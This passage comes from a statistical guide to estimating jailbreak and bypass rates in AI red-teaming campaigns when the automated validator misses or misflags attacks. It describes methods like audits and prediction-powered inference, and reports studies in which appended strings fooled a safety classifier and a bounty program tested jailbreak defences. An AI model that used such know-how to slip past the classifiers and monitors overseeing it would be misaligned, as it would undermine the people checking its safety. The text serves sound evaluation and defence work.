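A calibration suite of 100 known failures can't exclude any of these values, since even a perfect score leaves an upper limit of 3.7%. The bottom row's estimate is negative, which is impossible. Software that rounds negative estimates up to zero would give a plausible-looking answer that is just as wrong, because the team has 36 confirmed bypasses among its scored attempts.

Raising the assumed false positive rate by one percentage point would lower the agent-skills survey's estimate by about one point, from 26.5% to 25.5%. The same change lowers the campaign's estimate by a similar amount, which halves it.

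The team can avoid this problem because people have read all 40 flagged attempts and found exactly four false alarms. It can remove those from the count and divide the confirmed rate of 1.8% by the recall of 0.8 to get 2.25%. The remaining uncertainty is about recall. If the 80% came from the 50 planted bypasses described earlier, its interval of 67% to 89% would give a bypass rate between 2.0% and 2.7%. The range would be wider without the assumption that the validator catches real bypasses as often as planted ones.

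When a validator flags nothing, the correction can't recover a rate. The numerator becomes $-\phi$, so the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the recall. Zhang and colleagues make this point about their coffee-ordering agent, whose gate caught none of the 23 defects that people confirmed in one batch. They conclude that, without human data, a rate of zero puts no limit on the true rate.

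That conclusion is right when recall is unknown, but a team that knows its validator's recall can calculate an upper limit. If the campaign's validator had flagged none of 2,000 attempts, the upper Wilson limit on the flagged rate would be 0.19%. The bypass rate could then plausibly be as high as 0.24% if recall were 80%, or 19% if recall were 1%.

Low recall also makes a non-zero count hard to correct. Zhang and colleagues calculate that if a gate reported defects in 10% of conversations, the true rate could be from 29% to 56%, assuming recall of 18% to 22% and specificity of 95% to 100%. They call the calculation illustrative because they didn't measure specificity and their recall figure was for recurring problems, not individual conversations.

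A team that only has to decide whether a defence meets a limit can adjust the limit instead of the rate, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does. If the defence must let through less than 5% of attacks, and the validator has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 0.2%, the equivalent limit on the flagged rate is $0.2\% + 0.798 \times 5\%$, or about 4.2%. The team then tests whether the flagged rate is convincingly below 4.2%. This avoids impossible estimates but still depends on the same two error rates.

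### Adding the audit to the confirmed count

The audit gives the team a simpler estimate that uses neither recall nor the false positive rate. The validator has divided the scored attempts into two groups, or strata: 40 flagged and 1,960 rejected. People have confirmed 36 bypasses in the first group, and the audit's two bypasses in 200 attempts suggest about 20 in the second. Adding the groups together gives

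$$\frac{36 + 1{,}960 \times \frac{2}{200}}{2{,}000} = \frac{55.6}{2{,}000} = 2.8\%.$$

This *two-stratum estimate* can't fall below the floor, because the team only adds to the confirmed count. Almost all its uncertainty comes from the second group. The audit interval runs from 5 to 70 missed bypasses, so the rate for the 2,000 attempts could be between 2.1% and 5.3%.

That range is rough because it includes only the audit's sampling error. The generator's long-run rate is slightly less certain, since another campaign might not produce 36 confirmed bypasses. If the attempts are independent, combining both errors with a standard approximation widens the range to about 1.9% to 5.4%.

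The simple Wilson interval for 36 bypasses in 2,000 attempts has an upper limit of 2.5%, which is below the best estimate of the true rate. A larger campaign would widen the gap. With ten times as many attempts and the same rates, the upper limit would be 2.0%.

Reading more rejected attempts would make the estimate more precise. If the team read 800 and found eight bypasses, the estimate would still be 2.8%, but the rough range would narrow to between 2.3% and 3.7%. Choosing the sample more carefully also helps. The stratified audit described earlier produced an estimate of 24 missed bypasses, for an overall rate of 3.0% and a range of about 2.7% to 5%. The lower end of that range is higher because reviewers had found 16 of the 24.

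The estimate still depends on the reviewers being right about the audit's two discoveries. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for reviewer mistakes when the reviewers' error rates are known. One condition is that, for a given true answer, those mistakes are independent of the validator's. That may not hold for jailbreaks, since the refusal sentences that fooled Gao's automated judges also fooled a human reviewer. With only two discoveries, having a second person check them is a better remedy.

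### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-powered inference*, or PPI, is a more general way to combine many automated verdicts with a few human labels. The team takes the flagged rate for the whole campaign, has people label a random sample of attempts, and subtracts the validator's average error in that sample. If $v_i$ is the validator's verdict on the $i$-th labelled attempt, $h_i$ is the human label and $k$ is the number of labelled attempts, the estimate is

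$$\hat{\alpha}_{\text{PPI}} = r - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(v_i-h_i).$$

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses a human-labelled sample to estimate the validator's average error, then subtracts that error from the flagged rate. A false alarm counts as +1, a miss as −1 and a correct verdict as zero. Suppose the validator flags 40 of 2,000 attempts, or 2.0%, and people label a random sample of 200 drawn from all the attempts, flagged or not. By chance, the sample contains eight flagged attempts, twice as many as expected. Seven are real bypasses and one is a false alarm, and the validator missed two other bypasses in the sample. The human labels alone would give a bypass rate of 9/200, or 4.5%. The validator's errors add up to −1 across the 200 attempts, an average of −0.5 percentage points. Subtracting this from the flagged rate of 2.0% gives a corrected rate of 2.5%.

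PPI++ refines PPI by adjusting how much weight the validator gets. A weight of zero uses only the human labels, and a weight of one gives ordinary PPI. A useless validator therefore does little harm, because its weight can be set near zero.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on simulated data in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. Each simulated test had 2,000 items, of which people labelled about 20, 100 or 200. The true rate ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judge was right 60% to 80% of the time on each class of item. They repeated each combination of settings 1,000 times and calculated 90% intervals.

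The uncorrected rate was often badly biased, and its intervals missed the true rate far too often. All the corrections reduced the bias, but Rogan–Gladen was still noticeably biased when people had labelled only about 20 items. Every corrected method had coverage close to 90% or above. The methods differed mainly in interval width, with PPI++ intervals typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from ordinary PPI. With the least accurate judges, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals, because the method divides by $\eta-\phi$, which was only 0.2.

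Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. They used three pairs of models and two automated judges, and gave each method human labels for 10% of the comparisons, or fewer than 50 per pair.

| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | From 0% to nearly 100% | Not comparable |
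| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76 to 96 |
| PPI | Slightly above 90% | 35 to 44 |
| PPI++ | Close to 90% | 27 to 30 |

An interval 76 points wide is nearly useless, even if it always contains the true value. These results don't transfer directly to a campaign with rare bypasses, because the lowest true rate in the simulations was 10% and the human preference rates in the Arena data were all close to 50%. At a true rate of 2.8%, a random sample of 200 attempts would contain five or six bypasses on average, so intervals that rely on large-sample approximations may perform worse.

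The ranking of the methods is still useful. For yes-or-no verdicts, Chen and colleagues prove that PPI++ with the best weight is equivalent in large samples to the two-stratum estimate, which estimates the share of real successes separately among flagged and rejected items. The hypothetical team also has an advantage over one that labels attempts completely at random. It has read all 40 flagged attempts and can spend the rest of its time on the rejected pool, whereas a random sample of 200 would include only about four flagged attempts.

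### When the error rates don't carry over

Every correction assumes that the validator's errors in the labelled data are typical of its errors in the campaign. Drawing the labelled data at random from the campaign ensures this, apart from sampling error, but taking it from a calibration suite, a published benchmark or last month's campaign does not.

The Rogan–Gladen correction can use labels from a different set of attacks because it needs only the validator's recall and false positive rate. These can stay the same when the share of successful attacks changes, so a team could measure them on a suite that is half bypasses and apply them to a campaign where bypasses are rare. This works only if the validator's verdict depends only on whether the attack succeeded, but in practice it also depends on the topic, the target model's writing style and the type of attack.

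The validator's recall may therefore be different for a new attack than for the attacks in the calibration set. Suppose the validator catches 80% of the older kinds of bypass but only 30% of a new kind, and the new attack succeeds in 6% of attempts. The team would confirm bypasses in 1.8% of attempts, divide by 0.8, and report 2.25%. The corrected number looks more careful but is still less than half the true rate.

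Gao showed how far recall can fall when someone targets the validator. The HarmBench classifier had caught 97% of harmful responses in ordinary testing. Gao took 30 harmful responses that it had confidently flagged and used its published weights to search for a short string to add at the end, leaving the harmful text unchanged. This changed the verdict in 21 cases. Few attackers would try to fool the validator, but an attack generator that rewrites thousands of prompts might accidentally elicit responses that the validator misclassifies.

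Ordinary differences between target models can also affect a validator's accuracy. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the HarmBench classifier was 45% accurate on Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unmodified harmful requests and 58% accurate on Gemma 27B's. Both figures are low partly because of the screening described earlier, but the gap suggests that error rates measured on one model may not apply to another.

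In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) simulated reusing one model's error rates to correct another's score. The two models' true scores differed by five percentage points. When the judge's $\eta-\phi$ was 0.3 for the first model and 0.6 for the second, the shared Rogan–Gladen correction gave a more biased comparison than no correction, and its intervals contained the true difference less often. PPI++ stayed close to the intended coverage because it used separate labels for each model.

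Fiedler then found the same problem with real exam questions. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had an $\eta-\phi$ of 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. One comparison using shared error rates ranked the two models in the wrong order with high confidence. A red team comparing two defences could make the same mistake. Fiedler recommends first measuring $\eta-\phi$ separately for each model, and warns that failing to find a difference doesn't prove that sharing error rates is safe.

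Measuring error rates separately for each condition removes this bias but needs many labels. Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, and used an automatic scorer to detect answers that treated them as real. The scorer's overall F1 was 0.916, but its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six prompt wordings. With only 48 labelled responses for each wording, these differences could be due to chance.

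Crayton also tried to correct a comparison between two of the wordings. The scorer's labels gave a gap of 11.3 percentage points. The Rogan–Gladen correction reduced this to 3.2 points, with an interval from −14.6 to +19.7. Labelling the same responses directly gave a gap of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. The reference labels came from a language model, so they may also contain errors, but the direct comparison was still far more informative than the correction.

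For a new attack, the team should read a fresh sample of that attack's rejected attempts before correcting its count. If it can't, it should publish the confirmed count as a lower bound, without applying the old recall figure. Applying one recall figure to every attack also can't fix a misleading ranking, because it multiplies all the confirmed rates by the same number.

### Multiplying by precision

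Gao recommends a quick correction that needs only one error rate:

$$\text{corrected rate} \approx \text{reported rate} \times \text{precision}.$$

Multiplying the flagged rate by precision corrects for false alarms but not for misses. As shown earlier, the product equals $\eta\alpha$, the true rate times recall. It therefore estimates a lower bound on the true rate, and is close to the true rate only if the validator misses almost nothing.

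In Gao's data, multiplying the flagged rate by the classifier's precision brings one classifier close to the human rate but moves another further from it. Human labelers judged 45% of the responses harmful. The HarmBench classifier flagged 53%, which the adjustment lowers to 44%. Phi-3.5-mini flagged only 36%, which the adjustment lowers to 29%. Gao acknowledges that the adjustment doesn't fix low recall, but still recommends that all papers report the adjusted rate beside the raw one.

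*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses the same shortcut for its "corrected" success rates. Its labels cover only flagged responses, so the corrected rates are good evidence that false alarms had inflated some results. They are weaker evidence about which attack is most successful, because the judge may have missed more successes from some attacks than from others.

Multiplying by precision is most defensible when reviewers have also checked rejected attempts and found few misses. In the audits behind *Defense-as-Skill*, reviewers overturned none of the judges' failure verdicts they sampled, so this shortcut would probably have given a reasonable estimate there. But the paper warns that a clean sample doesn't mean the judges never miss an attack.

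Precision also has to be measured on the campaign itself, because it depends on how often attacks succeed. The detector described earlier, with 90% recall and a 10% false positive rate, has a precision of 90% on a test where half the attacks succeed. In a campaign where 2% succeed, it would flag 11.6% of attempts, and multiplying by 90% would give 10.4%, which is five times the true rate and therefore not a lower bound. In the hypothetical campaign, the team measures precision by reading the 40 flagged attempts, and 2.0% × 90% gives 1.8%, the same lower bound it already had.

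## Writing the result, and judging someone else's

The hypothetical team has a lower bound, an audited estimate and several error rates. Most people will read only a sentence or two about these results, so the team has to choose the right number to put there and say whether it is likely to be too high or too low.

### A statement for the campaign

The team could write:

> Reviewers confirmed 36 bypasses in 2,100 attempts, or 1.7% (95% Wilson interval: 1.2% to 2.4%). This is a lower bound because it does not count bypasses that the validator missed. After auditing a random sample of rejected attempts, we estimate a bypass rate of 2.8% among scored attempts (approximate 95% range: 1.9% to 5.4%).

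The rate in the first sentence is out of all 2,100 attempts, so it is 1.7% instead of the 1.8% for scored attempts. This counts the 100 unscoreable attempts as failures, which is the safe choice for a lower bound. The audited estimate covers only scored attempts because the team drew its audit sample from those.

The first interval ends below the team's best estimate because it accounts only for chance variation in the number of confirmed bypasses. If others are likely to quote the first sentence alone, the team could instead write "at least 1.2%", the lower limit under both Wilson's method and the exact method.

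A table can hold the details that readers need to interpret these numbers. The entries here are as hypothetical as the campaign.

| Item | Entry | What readers could get wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | The agent sends protected data outside the company, and the mail log confirms it | They might count an agent's false claim to have leaked data |
| Unit | One attack and the response to it | They might read 1.7% as a share of goals |
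| Budget | One attack generator; 2,100 attempts fixed in advance; no early stopping | They might compare the rate with that of a longer search |
| Unscoreable attempts | 100; the confirmed rate would be 6.5% if all were bypasses | They might assume that every attempt had a verdict |
| Calibration suite | Flagged 0 of 100 known failures and 40 of 50 known bypasses | They couldn't tell whether the validator worked at all |
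| Audit | Two bypasses in 200 of the 1,960 rejected attempts, drawn at random | They might take the lower bound for the true rate |
| Validator | Model version, prompt, pass mark and the code that reads the verdict | They might apply the error rates to a different validator |

The last row matters because a validator with a familiar name may not be the one that was originally tested. Nguyen and colleagues used StrongReject's scoring instructions with a different model, Qwen3-30B, and warn that accuracy checks on the original don't apply to this version. They also used the same model to help write or guide some of the attacks it later scored. They recommend disclosing such overlaps, and testing unmodified requests with the same number of tries to show how much of an attack's success comes from repetition.

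Developers could tune their systems to satisfy a fully disclosed validator. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a compromise in which the industry consortium MLCommons publishes its judge's scoring rules and error rates, but shows the judge's component models and prompts only to authorised reviewers.

A team should also report the audit's results separately for flagged and rejected attempts. *Defense-as-Skill* describes a balanced sample in which people agreed with the final judge 98% of the time. Every error was a false success, so the judge was right about roughly 96% of the attempts it flagged and all of those it rejected. Readers can work this out only because the paper gives the direction of the errors.

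A detailed log of every attempt lets others reanalyse the result. Chouldechova and colleagues ran new experiments for their case study because the logs from earlier work weren't detailed enough.

### Attack claims and defence claims

A lower bound is cautious evidence that attackers can break a defence, because missed bypasses and weak attackers only mean that the problem is worse than reported. *Proteus* (2026), which describes an automated red team that evolves malicious add-ons for AI agents, uses a lower limit this way. Its researchers decided in advance to call the attacks strongly transferable if at least 70% of the add-ons evolved against one auditing program also got past another. The observed rate was 50 of 57, or 87.7%, with a lower Wilson limit of 76.8%. That limit assumes the 57 results are independent, but it would stay above 70% even if they carried only as much information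 as 26 independent results.

The same errors are dangerous in a claim that a defence holds. "Only 1.7% of attacks got through" would be a careless summary of the hypothetical campaign because it leaves out every bypass that the validator missed. The team needs an upper limit instead. The audit's range goes up to 5.4% of scored attempts, or about 108 of the 2,000. If all 100 unscoreable attempts were bypasses too, the total would be 208 of 2,100, or about 10%, so the team can claim only that no more than about one in ten attempts from this generator gets through. If it read the 100 unscoreable transcripts and found no bypasses, the limit would fall to about 5%.

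Neither limit covers a stronger attacker. The best a team can do is recruit skilled people, give them time and a reason to succeed, and report how hard they tried. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic to test classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They invited 405 people to extract answers to ten prohibited questions, offered rewards of up to $15,000, and estimate that participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give, and nobody got more than six answers about as detailed as the unrestricted model's.

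This criterion suits their claim about "universal" jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a domain. It doesn't support the broader claim that the classifiers block all harmful answers, and they acknowledge that participants extracted some harmful information.

They also disclose that one submission seemed to be a universal jailbreak, but they traced it to a deployment error that let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after a classifier had flagged the output. They attribute this to the infrastructure, not the classifiers. That is fair if the target defence is the classifier alone, but if it is the deployed product, the submission should count, because a real attacker could have exploited the same error. Sharma and colleagues describe what happened, so readers can decide whether to count it.

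An interval would add little here. Even if all 405 people had taken part, the upper Wilson limit on the share of similar people who could succeed would be 0.9%. But one person who finds a universal jailbreak can publish it for everyone else, so a low success rate among attackers isn't very reassuring. The participants' skill and effort are better evidence.

The version of the defence matters too. The 3,000 hours of attacks targeted a prototype that refused substantially more requests than later versions. A later version increased refusals on ordinary traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and refused over 95% of held-out jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the unguarded model. Those results come from automated tests, so the later version can't be credited with surviving the 3,000 hours of attacks on the prototype.

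### Comparing two floors

Teams often measure a system before and after adding a defence, then subtract one rate from the other. This can mislead if each rate is a lower bound. Suppose a defence cuts the true bypass rate from 10% to 5%, while the validator's recall falls from 0.8 to 0.3. The confirmed rate would fall from 8% to 1.5%, an apparent cut of 81%, when the real cut is 50%. With subscripts 1 and 2 for before and after,

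$$\frac{\eta_2\alpha_2}{\eta_1\alpha_1} = \frac{\eta_2}{\eta_1}\times\frac{\alpha_2}{\alpha_1} = 0.375 \times 0.5 \approx 0.19.$$

The reported rate falls to 19% of its earlier value partly because the defence works and partly because the validator now misses a larger share of bypasses. A change in recall can also hide a real improvement. If recall had risen from 0.4 to 0.8 while the true rate halved, both lower bounds would be 4% and the defence would appear useless.

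Recall is quite likely to fall when a new filter stops the obvious bypasses and leaves the subtle ones. A defence can also disrupt the test itself. Maiorano (2026), in *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, ran a vulnerability scanner against small test servers with different defences. One server had only usage controls, including a limit of five requests per second. The scanner reported nine findings of leaked sensitive information on an undefended server and none on this one, although nothing on it removed such information from its replies. The rate limit cut off the scanner's sequence of requests before the step that would have exposed the leak. An attacker who sent requests more slowly would presumably have succeeded. Jailbreak findings also fell from 12 to zero, though the server had no jailbreak filter.

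Subtracting raw flagged rates has a similar problem. Maple and colleagues gave eight open-weight models 264 hazardous prompts, both unmodified and rewritten as jailbreaks. The measured rate of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, and their headline result is the 7.57 percentage point difference. If the judge had the same recall $\eta$ and false positive rate $\phi$ in both conditions, the measured difference would be $\eta-\phi$ times the true one, so it would be too small. If the judge's errors changed between conditions, the measured difference could be wrong in either direction.

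Their published error rates can't settle this. The judge missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Such a judge would flag at least 37.9% of any large set of responses, yet both headline rates are far lower. The judge's false positive rate in the benchmark must therefore have been much lower, perhaps because the benchmark contained more plain refusals. Maple and colleagues warn that the errors may not cancel. Three of the five larger models appeared safer under attack, and the paper lists the judge's behaviour as one possible reason.

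A team can compare the two conditions properly by auditing both. The next table continues the example of a defence that halves the true rate, assuming 2,000 attempts in each condition and no false alarms. The audit counts are close to what the team should expect.

| | Without the defence | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed bypasses among flagged attempts | 160 | 30 |
| Bypasses in a random 400 rejected attempts | 9 | 14 |
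| Estimated bypass rate | 10.1% | 4.9% |
| Range allowing for the audit's sampling error | 9.1% to 11.9% | 3.6% to 7.2% |

The estimates recover the true reduction of about half. For a more cautious claim, the team can subtract the top of the second range from the bottom of the first, which gives a reduction of about 1.9 percentage points among the attempts it made.

### Checking a published interval

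Pratap and colleagues disclose a lot about their tests of jailbreak defences, including the Wilson formula, the unit, the sample sizes and the judge model. They also say that their attacks came mostly from public sources and weren't adapted to the defences. Such attacks can still support their conclusion that the defences fail, because an attacker who adapted to a defence could presumably do at least as well. The same attacks would be weak evidence that a defence works.

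The paper's Wilson intervals don't make its success rates lower bounds. The rates count every response that the judge, Llama Guard 3, labelled a success, so false positives may have inflated them. Three people checked a subset of the labels, but the paper doesn't report the subset's size or the judge's precision and recall, so readers can't tell whether the rates are more likely to be too high or too low.

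Missing results could also change one of the paper's comparisons. The defence with the lowest average success rate hides random words in a prompt and asks the model to fill them in. Attacks succeeded 10.7% of the time against it, compared with 13.3% without a defence. But 43 of its 600 runs ended in software errors, and the rate excludes them. About 59 of the other 557 runs must have been successes. If all 43 excluded runs would have succeeded, the rate would be 17%, and the defence would look harmful. If none would have, the rate would be just under 10%. Readers can calculate this range because Pratap and colleagues report how many runs ended in errors.

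### Checking a published floor

Dhananjeyan and U (2026), in *The Exclusion Ratchet*, call their figures floors and test the program that produced them. They studied a public collection of detection rules, which are patterns that raise an alert when they match activity in a computer's logs. When a rule raises too many false alarms, its maintainers often add an exclusion to make it ignore some harmless activity. Of 8,234 revisions, the program classified 1,642 as adding exclusions and 304 as removing them, a ratio of 5.4 to 1.

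They argue that the true ratio is higher because the program misses some ways of narrowing a rule, such as replacing two specific exclusions with a broader one. To measure the program's errors, one of the authors labelled 120 revisions without seeing the maintainers' explanations. Of the 58 flagged revisions the author could classify, 48 added exclusions, so the precision is 82.8%, with a Wilson interval from 71.1% to 90.4%. They estimate recall at 91.1%.

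Recall is higher than precision, so the raw count of 1,642 is probably too high. Multiplying it by precision gives about 1,359 correctly flagged revisions, and dividing that by recall gives about 1,490 in total. The labelling can't establish the true ratio of additions to withdrawals, because it didn't test whether the withdrawals were genuine. If all 304 were, the ratio would be about 4.9 to 1, below the supposed floor. If the program had overcounted withdrawals by a larger proportion than additions, the ratio would be above 5.4.

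The recall estimate is also much less certain than it looks. In 5,861 of the revisions, the program detected no change to the exclusions. The author labelled a sample of these, could reach a decision on 13, and found no missed additions. The upper Wilson limit for 0 out of 13 is 23%. If the program missed additions in 23% of the 5,861 revisions, it missed more than 1,300, and recall would fall to about 48%. That many misses seems unlikely among revisions where the program detected no change, but 13 cases can't rule them out.

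The author couldn't decide 27 of the 120 cases (22.5%) and left them out of both estimates. Eight of these were revisions that the program had flagged. Counting all eight as errors would lower precision to 73%, and counting them all as correct would raise it to 85%. A red team can do the same calculation for transcripts that its reviewers can't decide.

Dhananjeyan and U also estimate that 86.7% of exclusions remain after three years, and call this a lower bound. The program treats an exclusion as removed once the number of exclusions in the rule returns to its earlier level, even if the maintainer removed a different one. Dhananjeyan and U conclude that this method can only overstate removals, but it can also miss them. Suppose a maintainer adds exclusion A to a rule that has none, then adds B, then removes A. One exclusion remains, so the number hasn't returned to zero and the program still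 records A as present. The 86.7% may be close to the truth, but it isn't guaranteed to be a lower bound. Anyone checking a claimed lower bound should look for errors that could make the estimate too high.

### When the answer key is incomplete

In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared tools that search source code for vulnerabilities, including one made by their employer, Snyk. They tested the tools on 20 web applications with 108 known vulnerabilities and counted a finding as correct only if it matched one of them. The list may omit real vulnerabilities, so a correct finding could be counted as wrong, which makes the measured precision a lower bound.

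They reviewed 15 unmatched findings that several tools had reported but Snyk's had not. Thirteen were real, and at least seven of those were new vulnerabilities of the kinds the benchmark was meant to cover. All seven worked when tested against the running applications. Findings that several tools report are more likely to be real, so the share of real findings among all unmatched ones is probably lower than 13 out of 15.

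A strict matching rule lowers measured precision too. A finding counted only if it was within two lines of the listed location. One version of OpenAI's scanner, Codex Security, placed 80 of the 108 vulnerabilities in the right file but matched only 34 under this rule, so its measured precision of 12.7% partly reflects how it reports locations.

An incomplete list of vulnerabilities can make a tool's recall look too high. Snyk's tool matched 89 of the 108 known vulnerabilities, or 82%. Adding the seven new ones, all of which it had missed, would lower its recall to 77%. This exaggerates the drop, because Tal and colleagues reviewed only findings that Snyk's tool had not reported. But recall will generally be overestimated if a tool tends to miss the same vulnerabilities as the people who wrote the list.

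A red team has the same problem if the people who label its calibration data overlook some bypasses. Each overlooked bypass that the validator correctly flags counts as a false alarm, so its measured precision is too low. If the validator tends to overlook the same bypasses as people do, its measured recall is too high. If the team then multiplies its flagged rate by that precision and divides by that recall, both errors lower its estimate of the bypass rate. The result could still serve as a cautious figure for a claim that the defence can be broken, but it would overstate the defence's strength. Before scoring the validator, the team should have someone reread every apparent false alarm and a random sample of the cases that both the labellers and the validator marked as failed attacks.
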